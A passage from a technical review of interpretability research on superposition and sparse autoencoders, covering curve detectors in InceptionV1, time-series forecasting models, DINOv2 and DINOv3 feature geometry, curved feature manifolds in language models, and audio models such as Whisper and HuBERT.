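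The image classifier InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes and has 1,024 dimensions in its last layer, so each class could have its own dimension without superposition. If the network does use superposition, the reason must be the features it computes before the last layer.

Language models also provide indirect evidence. Shi and colleagues note that the loss of openly available models falls roughly in inverse proportion to their width, as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. This supports the superposition picture but is not decisive, because other mechanisms could produce the same relation.

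### Curves and mixed neurons in InceptionV1

Researchers first looked for shared storage in image networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists work from 2016 onwards in which researchers found neurons in these networks that fire on unrelated things. Many of the best-known examples, including a neuron that fires on both cat faces and car fronts, come from InceptionV1 and the Circuits thread, a series of articles that includes *Zoom In* (2020).

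Neurons in language models are also hard to describe. According to the LessWrong post, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, and only 5,203 of them (under 2%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activity. But a neuron can be hard to describe in words without being in superposition, and no comparable figure is available for InceptionV1.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked beyond single neurons by training SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each training image, favoring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those on plain backgrounds, produced small ones. This is some evidence that activity in these layers is concentrated at a few positions, though a position with small activations could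 still have many active features.

The results are individual examples. In the second layer, one latent responded to a gradient in brightness. Earlier researchers had been unable to classify the neuron that contributed most to this latent. The SAE split the neuron into latents for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and more complex patterns. A neuron in a later layer responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The SAE split it into one latent for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

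The title refers to a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. Earlier researchers had found gaps in this family, meaning orientations that no neuron preferred. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some latents matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in the gaps.

The new detectors show that InceptionV1 has information about these orientations that is not visible when looking at neurons one at a time. They are weaker evidence that it stores more features than dimensions, because orientation varies continuously and an SAE can divide it into ten detectors or fifty, depending on the SAE's width and penalty. If one neuron responds to curves at 30 degrees and another to curves at 60, both may respond moderately to a curve at 45 degrees. Their joint response is then a new direction, but it requires no additional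 dimension or feature.

The "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, are better candidates for superposition. Gorton's SAE split one of them mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. As she increased the sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the double latent fell and those of the single-curve latents rose. This suggests that the double latent was an imperfection of the SAE and that the network represents two curves with one neuron. To show that this saves space, one would need to know how many other features share the same neurons.

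Gorton originally trained separate SAEs on the branches of two InceptionV1 layers. The branches are parallel groups of neurons with filters of different sizes, and she expected each feature to stay within one branch. When she trained an SAE on a whole layer, she found that many features spanned several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most specialised latent had only about 80% of its positive weight on a single branch. In a much later layer, most latents were spread more widely.

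*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) goes further and reports examples of features spread over several layers. If such features are common, a layer-by-layer count will include some more than once. But a feature can be spread over many neurons without overlapping any other feature, as in the code rotated by 45 degrees, so neither result measures how tightly features are packed.

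### A forecasting network with little sign of superposition

The strongest negative result comes from time series. Yıldırım studied PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and exchange rates. It cuts each series into short overlapping patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Yıldırım trained single-layer versions on eight standard datasets, at four forecasting distances each, and examined the hidden activations of the feed-forward block, which had between 32 and 256 dimensions.

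For each of the 32 settings, he trained SAEs with half as many latents as the layer had dimensions, equally many, and four times as many. He then ran the network on the reconstructions and measured how much the squared error of its forecasts changed. The average difference between the smallest and largest SAEs was 0.214% of the forecasting error. If the layer stored many more features than it had dimensions, the smallest SAE should have missed most of them and the largest should have done much better.

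On the electricity data at the shortest distance, replacing the hidden activations with zeros more than doubled the error, so the forecasts depend on them. An SAE with only half as many latents as dimensions raised the error by just 3.3%. It therefore kept about 97% of the layer's contribution, while Bricken and colleagues' SAE, with eight latents per neuron, kept 79% in a language model. The two measures are not identical, but this forecasting layer needs fewer directions than it has dimensions, which is very different from the picture of millions of features.

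In other settings the test was unlikely to detect a difference. In 23 of the 32 settings, the half-width dictionary raised the error by less than 0.5% or lowered it, so a wider dictionary had almost no room to improve the result. On several datasets, even removing the hidden activations entirely changed the error by only a few percent.

Reporting the result as a share of the total error also hides some differences. On the traffic data at a distance of 336 time steps, removing the activations raised the error by 12.3%, while the half-width dictionary raised it by 3.0% and the widest by 1.2%. As a share of the layer's contribution, the loss fell from about 24% to 10%, so a wider dictionary did help here.

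In the same setting, the half-width SAE averaged 0.3 active latents per patch, so at least 70% of patches had none. The SAE output the same vector for all of these patches. Yıldırım compared the SAEs with a baseline that set activations to zero, but not with one that set them to their average. Without that second comparison, it is hard to say how much of the SAEs' success comes from features and how much from a constant output.

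He tested whether the sparsity penalty was too strong. Weakening it by a factor of 100 raised L0 from 5 to 144 for the largest dictionary on the weather data, and the other datasets showed the same pattern. However, he gives forecasting results only for the original penalty, so the larger dictionaries might still outperform the smaller ones when more latents are active.

Yıldırım also counts unused latents as evidence against superposition, but only the traffic data had many of them. There, more than half of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired at three of the four distances. On the other datasets, at most 7% were unused. On one dataset with 32 dimensions, about 122 of 128 latents fired at least once. This network would have almost four features per dimension if we counted latents the way people do when they take the number of latents in a language model as proof of superposition.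 Yıldırım rightly objects that active latents need not matter to the forecast, but this objection applies equally to language models.

In a third test, he made the ten most active latents five times as strong. The forecasts moved by only about 0.03 standard deviations of the data on average, which suggests that none of these latents affects the output much. The test doesn't show how many features there are, because a network can also spread a computation over many redundant parts.

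The choice of layer limits the conclusion further. The hidden activations are the widest part of the network, with twice as many dimensions as the residual stream, so superposition is least necessary there. Yıldırım sees the choice as a strength because features should be easiest to separate in that layer. The residual stream, which has as few as 16 dimensions, would have been a harder test.

He claims only that superposition isn't necessary for competitive forecasts. His single-layer network closely matches the published PatchTST on some datasets, but its error on one is up to 16% higher. Very simple linear models also do well on these benchmarks, so the data may contain few features that help with forecasting. If so, the toy models of Elhage and colleagues would predict this result.

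### Larger time-series models

Bigger networks trained on many kinds of time series look more like language models, at least on the surface. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. The model uses a language model's architecture and turns each value of a series into one of 4,096 tokens. The SAEs had 8,192 latents for 1,024 dimensions, with 64 active at a time.

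The share of latents in use rose from 4.8% (about 390) in an early layer of the encoder to 23.3% (about 1,900) in a middle layer and 54.0% (about 4,400) in the last layer. The early layer used fewer latents than it had dimensions, while the last layer used four times as many latents as it had dimensions. Since the three SAEs were the same size, the difference must come from the layers or from how well training went. Mishra didn't vary the dictionary's width, so there is no direct counterpart to Yıldırım's test.

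Mishra removed latents one at a time in 392 experiments, and the forecasts got worse every time, but this probably doesn't show that the model uses all of them. In the largest set of experiments, with 200 latents of the last encoder layer, each removal raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. When Mishra removed the same number of latents cumulatively, the error hardly changed. The increase of 2.37 most likely comes from replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, regardless of which latent is removed.

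The middle layer gives better evidence. The typical increase there was 1.26, but the largest was 38.61, and removing 64 latents together raised the error from 2.6 to 25.3. Some latents in this layer evidently matter a great deal, and many of them respond to sudden changes in the level of a series.

Other studies of large time-series models have similar findings. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports sparse latents that match coherent patterns over time. *TimeSAE* (2026) analyses a model called MOMENT-1-large with an SAE that explains 79% of the variance while 99.9% of its latents are inactive. A wide dictionary can have hundreds of active latents even when nearly all of its latents are inactive. The SAEs that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP had 300 to 700 active latents, but about 99% of their latents were inactive.

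*Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that the middle layers of leading models contain redundant components, and that removing them has little effect on the forecasts. So if removing or amplifying a latent in a time series model has little effect, the latent may represent nothing useful, or another part of the network may do the same job.

The evidence doesn't show that time series as such lead to less superposition than language. PatchTST and Chronos differ in size by several orders of magnitude, in how they receive the data, and in how varied their training data are. Running Yıldırım's width test on a large model, or on a series of models of increasing size trained on the same data, would help most.

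### Cells and graphs

The same difficulties appear in networks for other kinds of data. Shi and colleagues describe work by Kendiukhov on two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. SAEs for all the models' layers produced 82,525 latents for one model and 24,527 for the other. 99.8% of the latents are not among the leading singular vectors, the orthogonal directions that capture the most variance, and Kendiukhov takes this as a sign of superposition. But features that each have their own dimension would also be missing from those vectors if their variances were similar, because the vectors would then be arbitrary mixtures of the features.

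Between 29% and 59% of the latents matched entries in biological databases. A harder test used experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of individual genes in living cells. Only 3 of 48 genes that regulate others produced a response in the latents specific to their known targets. The latents may capture which genes are active together but not which genes control others.

Pertl and colleagues measured overlap directly in three graph neural network architectures trained on artificial tasks with known concepts. The overlap between concept directions changed with the width of the network in distinct phases, as in toy models. The concepts also overlapped less when the step that combines information from a graph's nodes into one vector picked out the strongest values more sharply. A network's architecture can therefore change how much its features overlap even when the data stay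 the same.

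## Single directions or larger regions in vision models

Counting features first requires deciding what a single feature looks like. Most counts so far assume that a feature is one direction and that the directions are nearly orthogonal, the third and fourth of the five claims. Researchers have examined both claims closely in DINOv2, an image network that Meta trained on photographs without labels or captions.

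### What the DINOv2 dictionary contains

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 latents mentioned earlier. Each latent's direction had to be a weighted average of real activations (in practice, of 128,000 cluster centres). With this constraint, repeated training runs give similar dictionaries, which ordinary SAEs often fail to do.

Some latents respond to something other than the content of the patch they fire on. One of the most important latents for classifying photographs of rabbits fires only when a rabbit is present, but it fires on the patches around the rabbit and not on the rabbit itself. The researchers found similar "Elsewhere" latents for many kinds of object. A heat map of such a latent would wrongly suggest that the network recognises rabbits by their backgrounds. Hundreds of other latents fire only on the registers,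 four extra tokens that belong to no patch. These respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur.

Three latents are dense, firing weakly throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Their density is to be expected, because every patch has a position. A linear decoder can recover a patch's exact position from the activations up to layer 8. In the last layers, the remaining information about position lies in a plane. Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have dense latents too.

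### Directions that overlap more than chance

Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary's directions with random ones and with a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement that makes the largest overlap as small as possible. The dictionary started out random, and training moved it away from the Grassmannian frame. Most pairs of directions overlap little, but more pairs than expected overlap strongly. The 100 latents that matter most for a given task, such as estimating depth, are also more similar to each other than random sets of latents.

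Part of this excess may come from unequal variance across dimensions. If the activations varied mainly in 100 of the 768 dimensions, the cosines between random directions within those 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.036. Fel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The constraint on the dictionary may add to the excess, because averages of real activations retain whatever those activations have in common. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations would be a fairer baseline.

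A few pairs of latents point in almost opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or left and right. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, opposite pairs represented unrelated features that seldom occurred together, but the two latents in these pairs often represent opposite ends of one scale. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. These pairs are therefore compatible with one direction per feature, as long as a feature's value can be negative.

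Another pair of latents, for vertical and horizontal lines, has a second possible explanation. A line looks the same after a 180-degree turn, so a network could represent its orientation $\theta$ by the coordinates $(\cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$, which put vertical and horizontal at opposite points on a circle. The two latents could then correspond to these two points, with the other orientations in between.

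Latents that fire together have slightly more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.28 between co-activation and similarity. Co-activation thus accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity. Even this weak relation is partly built in. If $Z$ holds the latent values, with one row per token, and $D$ holds the directions, then

$$\sum_{i,j} (Z^\top Z)_{ij}\,(D D^\top)_{ij} = \lVert ZD \rVert_F^2$$

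The left side multiplies each pair's co-activation by its similarity and adds up the results. The right side is the total squared length of the reconstructions, which is always positive. But a sparse code seldom uses two similar latents on the same patch, because the second adds little to the reconstruction, and this lowers the correlation. The figure of 0.28 therefore doesn't measure how strongly correlations in the data shape the network's own features.

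*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a network must keep some directions orthogonal to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. This is compatible with clusters in the dictionary. The direction for colour should not interfere with the direction for shape if the network is to recognise a blue banana, but the directions for two kinds of edge can overlap without harm to either.

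### Patches within one image

Fel and colleagues also looked at DINOv2's activations without a dictionary. For each image, they found the three leading principal components of the patch activations and displayed them as red, green and blue. The colours changed smoothly across the image and followed the outlines of objects. Position can't explain this pattern, because positional information corresponded mostly to the third and fifth components, and the maps stayed smooth after the researchers removed it.

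However, the smoothness is weak evidence against single directions. Neighbouring patches usually show neighbouring parts of the same surface, so any network that gives similar patches similar activations would produce smooth maps. This includes a network that stores each feature along its own direction, with values that vary gradually.

### Activations as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose an alternative to single directions, which they call the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It holds that an activation is a sum of a few parts, each of which is a weighted average of landmarks called archetypes. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, to "brown" among the colours and to "fluffy" among the textures. In symbols,

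$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1$$

where $S$ is the set of active groups, such as animals or colours, and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$. The weighted averages of two archetypes fill a line segment, and those of three fill a triangle. Adding every point of one such region to every point of another gives what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum.

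This is still a sum of vectors scaled by coefficients, but the coefficients within a group have to add up to 1. Under the linear representation hypothesis, "brown" can always double in strength, but in a mixture a patch can't be browner than the brown archetype. A concept is then a place in activation space rather than a direction that continues indefinitely.

The hypothesis has some support in how transformers work. An attention head moves information between tokens by taking weighted averages. For each token, it computes positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and outputs $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where the vectors $v_i$ are computed from the tokens. This output is a mixture whose archetypes are the $v_i$. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output, which preserves the mixture, and adds the results, so several heads together produce a sum of mixtures.

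But the vectors $v_i$ differ from image to image, whereas the hypothesis requires fixed archetypes. An activation also includes the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which don't compute averages. Language models use the same kind of attention, so this argument gives no reason to expect vision to be different.

The authors present three experimental results that, in their words, "should be read as compatible evidence, not proof":

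- The straight line between two patch activations quickly leaves the region where real activations lie, whereas a path through intermediate activations stays close to it. The path stays close by construction, since it runs from one real activation to the next. The straight line would also leave the region under the linear representation hypothesis. Halfway between a patch with one feature and a patch with another is a point with both features at half strength, which may be just as rare.
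- Mixtures of only about ten archetypes per image reconstructed its patches as well as the SAE did. These archetypes can fit the individual image, while the SAE has to use one dictionary for all images.
- The archetypes formed groups that were active together. The researchers saw this after sorting them by clustering, which can make groups look more distinct than they are. The SAE's latents showed no such clear groups.

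Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer can't reveal the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so activations that fill a hexagon could come from three independent scales or from two sets of three archetypes. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might distinguish between such possibilities.

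### Blocks of directions

In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel and colleagues kept the idea of a sparse sum but replaced the single direction with a block of $b$ directions, much as independent subspace analysis does for pixels. Their model of an activation is

$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

where $D_g$ contains the $b$ directions of block $g$, $z_g$ its $b$ coordinates, $S$ the few active blocks and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The coordinates within an active block can take any values, so the block can hold a circle, a sphere or a more irregular shape. To find the blocks and coordinates, one minimises

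$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - zD \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_{2,0}$$

The second term counts the active blocks. Suppose that each block is active with probability $\pi$, that its coordinates are then equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume $V$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The most probable code then minimises this expression with $\lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\big((1-\pi)V/\pi\big)$. The penalty for an active block is the same wherever in the block the activation lies. An SAE instead has a separate penalty for each active latent. If this limits it to one active latent for a curved feature, the best solution is to learn many latents, each covering a small part of the curve.

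Minimising the expression exactly is too hard, so the researchers trained three approximate versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The one they used most computes the coordinates of every block and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coordinate vectors.

The block-sparse featurizers were first tested on artificial data made by adding a few randomly placed circles, spheres and other shapes. On average, a single block could reconstruct between 0.93 and 0.97 of a shape's variance, close to the achievable maximum of 0.99, compared with about 0.53 for a single unit of a TopK SAE. However, the data exactly follow the model that the featurizers assume, and the score measures only how much of a shape one unit captures. A single direction captures at most half the variance of points spread evenly around a circle, and a third for a sphere. The test shows that block-sparse featurizers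 find blocks when blocks exist, but not that image networks have them or that the SAE lost the information.

### What it costs to name the active units

The true features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each code needs to describe an activation. The total includes the bits needed to identify the active units, to encode their coordinates and to encode the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary.

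Naming costs differ most. Choosing $k$ units out of $n$ takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits if every choice is equally likely. The same 24,576 directions can serve as 8,192 blocks of three or as separate latents:

| Code | Active units | Numbers to transmit | Bits to name the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of three directions | 16 of 8,192 | 48 | about 164 |
| Single directions | 48 of 24,576 | 48 | about 497 |

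Both codes use 48 coordinates, but the block code needs 333 fewer bits because one index identifies three directions. Larger blocks can waste bits, though, because the code transmits every coordinate of an active block even when the activation varies along only one of them.

To reconstruct 80% of the variance, roughly what classification from DINOv3 activations requires, the researchers' main featurizer always needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions. Its best block size was two to four. For a less constrained version, the best size was one to three, so single directions sometimes did as well. The researchers are more confident that blocks need fewer bits than about the exact numbers.

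The calculation somewhat overstates how many bits single directions need, because it treats all combinations of latents as equally likely. In practice, latents that describe the same object tend to fire together, and a code that used these correlations could identify them with fewer bits. If single latents always fired in the same groups of three, identifying 48 of them would also take only 164 bits. A block and a strongly correlated group of single directions would then describe the same thing.

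Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions each block uses. They used the stable rank, which is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the block's number of dimensions if the variation is spread evenly. On average it levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are typically two- to four-dimensional. But the number depends on the measure. By effective rank, which gives more weight to directions with little variance, the 16-dimensional blocks of two of the three featurizers used about ten dimensions. Most of a concept's variation may lie in about three dimensions, with smaller variations in several others.

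Some blocks correspond to physical properties. The researchers rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and searched for blocks that followed the lighting. One block tracked the amount of light reaching the object and another tracked the amount of shadow, both in all twelve models. This is good evidence that the network represents lighting separately from the object. But brightness is a single quantity, so representing it doesn't require a whole block.

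### One curve manifold in InceptionV1

The curve detectors of InceptionV1, where Gorton used an SAE to fill gaps, are a harder test because researchers already knew a lot about them. Fel and colleagues found a single block that was active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the curves as one closed loop, a feature manifold. They conclude that the many separate curve latents are a by-product of SAEs and that the network has one feature for curve orientation.

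The loop can be split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. A plain circle would have only the first wave, and random noise of the same strength put just 0.04% in each of the others. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so one angle takes up at least six dimensions of the layer. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which might explain why some neurons in the network respond to both.

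Whether this is one feature or many depends partly on how it is described. If each neuron in a ring responds to a narrow range of orientations, the activity moves from neuron to neuron as a curve turns and traces out a closed loop. Separate detectors would therefore be expected to produce the loop, and narrower ranges would make the higher-frequency waves stronger. The case for a single feature is strong for the SAE's latents, because their number depends on the width of the dictionary. The curve neurons, however, are part of the network, and later layers can use each of them individually.

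### Curved features in language models

Language models have feature manifolds too. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for features that don't break down into one-dimensional ones. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions that require counting forward through days or months.

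*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model must track the number of characters already in the current line. It represents this count on a low-dimensional curved manifold, which attention heads transform as part of the calculation. Sparse features divide the manifold into segments, with each feature active for a range of counts, much as place cells in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. This arrangement closely resembles the curve detectors of InceptionV1.

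Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar structures in Llama 3.1 8B for days, colours, ages and temperatures. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually.

They then asked how an SAE represents a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small fixed set of latents that span the space around it, or tile it with latents that each cover one region. The SAEs they studied mostly did something in between, which they call dilution. Many latents fired at once, some specific to a region and others not, so each latent alone carried little information about the feature. They prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold in $k$ dimensions if the reconstruction is accurate, $k$ of the dictionary's directions span the right space,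 and the cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a circle in a plane, the limit is one third. DINOv2's dictionary doesn't meet this condition because it contains nearly opposite pairs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee capture there.

*The Shape of Beliefs*, a 2026 paper by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, studied how language models represent estimates of a random quantity. These representations also lie on curved manifolds, so no single direction works everywhere. A set of linear probes, each covering one part of the manifold, works very well.

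Other researchers think that single directions can account for such shapes. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) distinguishes the manifold from the points on it. If the days of the week are seven points on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so a linear readout with a threshold can still detect Monday. Whether the days violate the claim of one direction per feature depends on whether "Monday" or "day of the week" counts as the feature.

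*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses an SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on embeddings from Google's Gemini, and keeps only the values of a few latents, without their directions. Plots of these values still show curved manifolds, which must come from how the latents fire together. This supports the view that circles arise from correlated features. However, the researchers chose the latents by looking for suitable examples, so the result shows that single-direction features can produce manifolds but not how often they do.

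The weekday circle is also in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) concludes that each day has its own spoke, after testing Llama 3.1 8B with 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". If the days formed a ring, one might expect uncertainty between Monday and Thursday to move the activation along it, past Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas with separate spokes the activation could combine the Monday and Thursday spokes.

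### A difference of kind or of degree

On the present evidence, the difference between vision and language is more likely to be one of degree than of kind. Continuous quantities are probably more common in images than in text, although a language model also has to represent dates, temperatures and line lengths. Curved features occur in both vision and language models, so they don't separate the two, and neither do dense latents or the argument from attention heads.

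The size of the difference between image and language models is still unknown, because Fel and colleagues report block sizes only for an image network. They suspect that blocks would suit language and video less well, because structure in those domains may be hierarchical or unfold over time. To test this, researchers could train the same featurizer on an image network and a language model of equal width, then compare which block size gives the shortest description for each. If the best size were about three for images and one for text, single directions would be a better approximation for text than for images. If it were three for both, the apparent difference would mostly reflect where researchers had looked for manifolds.

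### How much depends on the training objective

Any comparison between DINOv2 and a language model also compares two ways of training. DINOv2 learned by assigning whole images and hidden patches to prototypes, with 128,000 prototypes for each task. Its training also encouraged activations to spread out evenly. *Into the Rabbit Hull* points out that such training favours activations that are mixtures of landmarks. The archetypes might therefore reflect DINOv2's training more than any property of images. However, a small network sits between the activations and the prototypes, so the activations themselves don't have to be mixtures.

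DINOv3 belongs to the same family, so the estimate of two to four dimensions per concept may have the same problem. The curve manifold doesn't have this problem. It was found in InceptionV1, which learned from labels and has neither prototypes nor attention heads, so curved features evidently arise without them. The more specific idea of archetypes still needs testing on networks trained in other ways. The training objective can also affect the overall shape of the activations. *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (2026) describes training like DINOv2's as confining activations to the surface of a low-dimensional sphere.

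*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compared DINOv2 with the caption-trained CLIP, using an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on each model. One CLIP latent fired on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The closest DINOv2 latent also fired on the Brazilian images, but the images that activated it most showed lamps. Another CLIP latent responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, while DINOv2 had only separate latents for visual details such as crumpled metal.

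So a single direction in one image network may correspond to several in another. But the comparison uses only a few examples, and the researchers started from clear CLIP latents and looked for matches in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2 might have turned up clear latents that CLIP lacks.

Stevens and colleagues also tested whether features are independent. They suppressed a "sand" latent in every patch of a beach photograph. A classifier that labels each patch then relabeled the sand as earth or water but hardly changed its labels for the other patches. The researchers therefore call the latents "pseudo-orthogonal", but the result may only reflect sparsity. If the latent is already zero on a patch of sky, setting it to zero changes nothing there, whatever its direction.

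Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) made the broadest comparison of objectives in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, which covers 46 image networks. They asked, for example, whether the change from two to three follows the same direction for dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. Within each type of image, they paired similar pictures of two and three and took the difference between their activations. They then calculated the average cosine between these differences and the mean difference for either the same type of image or another type. The table gives the results for five of the networks, counting only values clearly above a random baseline.

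| Training | Cosine within a type | Pairs of types that share a direction (of 12) | Cosine for those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.45–0.59 | 4 | 0.03–0.05 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47–0.61 | 6 | 0.08–0.12 |
| Filling in hidden parts of images (MAE) | 0.52–0.67 | 2 | 0.30–0.34 |
| Captions (CLIP) | 0.51–0.74 | 12 | 0.08–0.29 |
| Captions (SigLIP) | 0.65–0.86 | 12 | 0.17–0.54 |

A common direction within a type is easy to find. The average difference equals the average activation for three minus the average for two, however the pictures are paired, so a common direction appears whenever these two averages are far enough apart. Nearly all the networks passed this test for every concept. Sharing a direction across types is harder, and the training objective seems to matter a great deal there, most clearly for handwritten digits. A written 3 looks nothing like three dots, and only the two networks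 trained on captions had a direction that carried over well between digits and the other types. The word "three" in the captions is a plausible link.

Networks trained without captions can also share directions between types when the images look alike. For the change from clean to dirty, the MAE network's direction for kitchens had cosines of about 0.6 with its directions for other rooms, higher than in either caption-trained network. Across all 46 networks, those whose directions were more consistent within types also tended to share more directions between types.

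A network that represents "three" differently for digits and for fingers doesn't necessarily violate the linear representation hypothesis, because it may have two features where people have one concept. But a direction found using one type of image will work poorly for monitoring or steering the network on another. The networks in the table also differ in size and training images, so the table can't isolate the effect of the training objective. To isolate it, researchers would have to train one architecture on the same photographs with labels, prototypes, hidden patches and captions in turn, and measure the overlaps and block sizes for each.

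## Speech, music and environmental sound

Training objectives differ even more in audio than in vision. Some let a network discard most of what a recording contains, while others require it to keep nearly all of it. Audio networks also take different inputs. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, takes a spectrogram, which gives the energy in a set of frequency bands over time on a logarithmic scale. HuBERT, a speech encoder from Meta, takes the waveform and uses convolutional layers to turn it into a sequence of vectors. Both networks use 50 frames per second, so each activation initially describes about 20 milliseconds of sound, before attention layers add information from the surrounding frames.

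The networks also have different jobs:

- A speech recogniser such as Whisper has to keep the words. It learned from 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts and can discard much of the voice and the background.
- A self-supervised encoder such as HuBERT learns without transcripts. A clustering algorithm sorts frames of speech into groups, and the network predicts the groups of frames hidden from it. It has to keep whatever helps to predict one stretch of speech from its surroundings.
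- A neural audio codec such as EnCodec compresses sound and has to rebuild the waveform. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, a quantizer replaces each vector with entries from fixed lists, and a decoder produces sound again. Hiss and echo that a recogniser can ignore have to survive.

If sparsity depends on how much a network can throw away, codecs should have the densest activations.

### Latents in Whisper and HuBERT

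*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of audio SAEs. It covers all 12 encoder layers of a small Whisper and a small HuBERT, with SAEs trained on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each SAE had 6,144 latents for 768 dimensions, with an average of 50 active per frame. The number of latents that fired at least once was two or more times the number of network dimensions, but as with the forecasting networks, this is not a count of features.

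To find out whether the latents recur, the researchers trained a second SAE on HuBERT from a different random start. They counted a latent as recurring if the frames on which it and some latent in the other SAE both fired made up more than half of the frames on which either fired. The table gives the share of the 6,144 latents that met this standard, and the share of HuBERT latents with a match in Whisper.

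| Layer | HuBERT twice, speech | HuBERT twice, music | HuBERT twice, other sounds | HuBERT and Whisper, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 41% | 37% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 44% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% | 30% | 2.9% |

The paper's main claim, that over half of the features recur, holds for late layers of HuBERT on speech but not for early layers.

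The poor match between HuBERT and Whisper may partly come from the strict matching standard. Two latents that fire equally often must share more than two thirds of their frames. If both detect the same 80-millisecond speech sound but one fires two frames later, they share only two of the six frames in which either fires, so they don't match. Two SAEs could also divide a continuous quantity such as pitch at different points. But two SAEs for HuBERT have many matches under the same standard, so strictness alone probably can't explain a figure below 3%. The two networks also differ in objective, training data and input format, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

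Some latents have clear meanings. Aparin and colleagues found latents for laughter, whispering, sighs and sneezes, and a pair in HuBERT that mark the beginning and end of speech. They found no reliable single latent for breathing or animal sounds.

They also labelled latents with phonemes, the basic sound units of a language, and reported that the labels matched the phoneme in 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. However, a frame counted as correct if any of its active latents had the right label. If 50 active latents had labels drawn at random from 40 phonemes, at least one would be right 72% of the time. The real labels aren't random and many latents have none, but the accuracy can't show that each phoneme has its own latent.

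### Erasing a vowel

If a concept has its own latent, deleting that latent should remove the concept. Aparin and colleagues tested this on HuBERT with recordings of five people pronouncing letters of the alphabet. They ranked the latents by how well each one distinguished the letter A from the other vowels, deleted them in that order, and repeatedly trained a new classifier on those that remained. The classifiers could barely recognise A after 1,152 deletions, or 19% of the latents, but they still recognised the other vowels until more than 27% were gone. The abstract gives 19–27% as the share that must be deleted to erase a concept, but the upper figure is where the damage spreads to other vowels.

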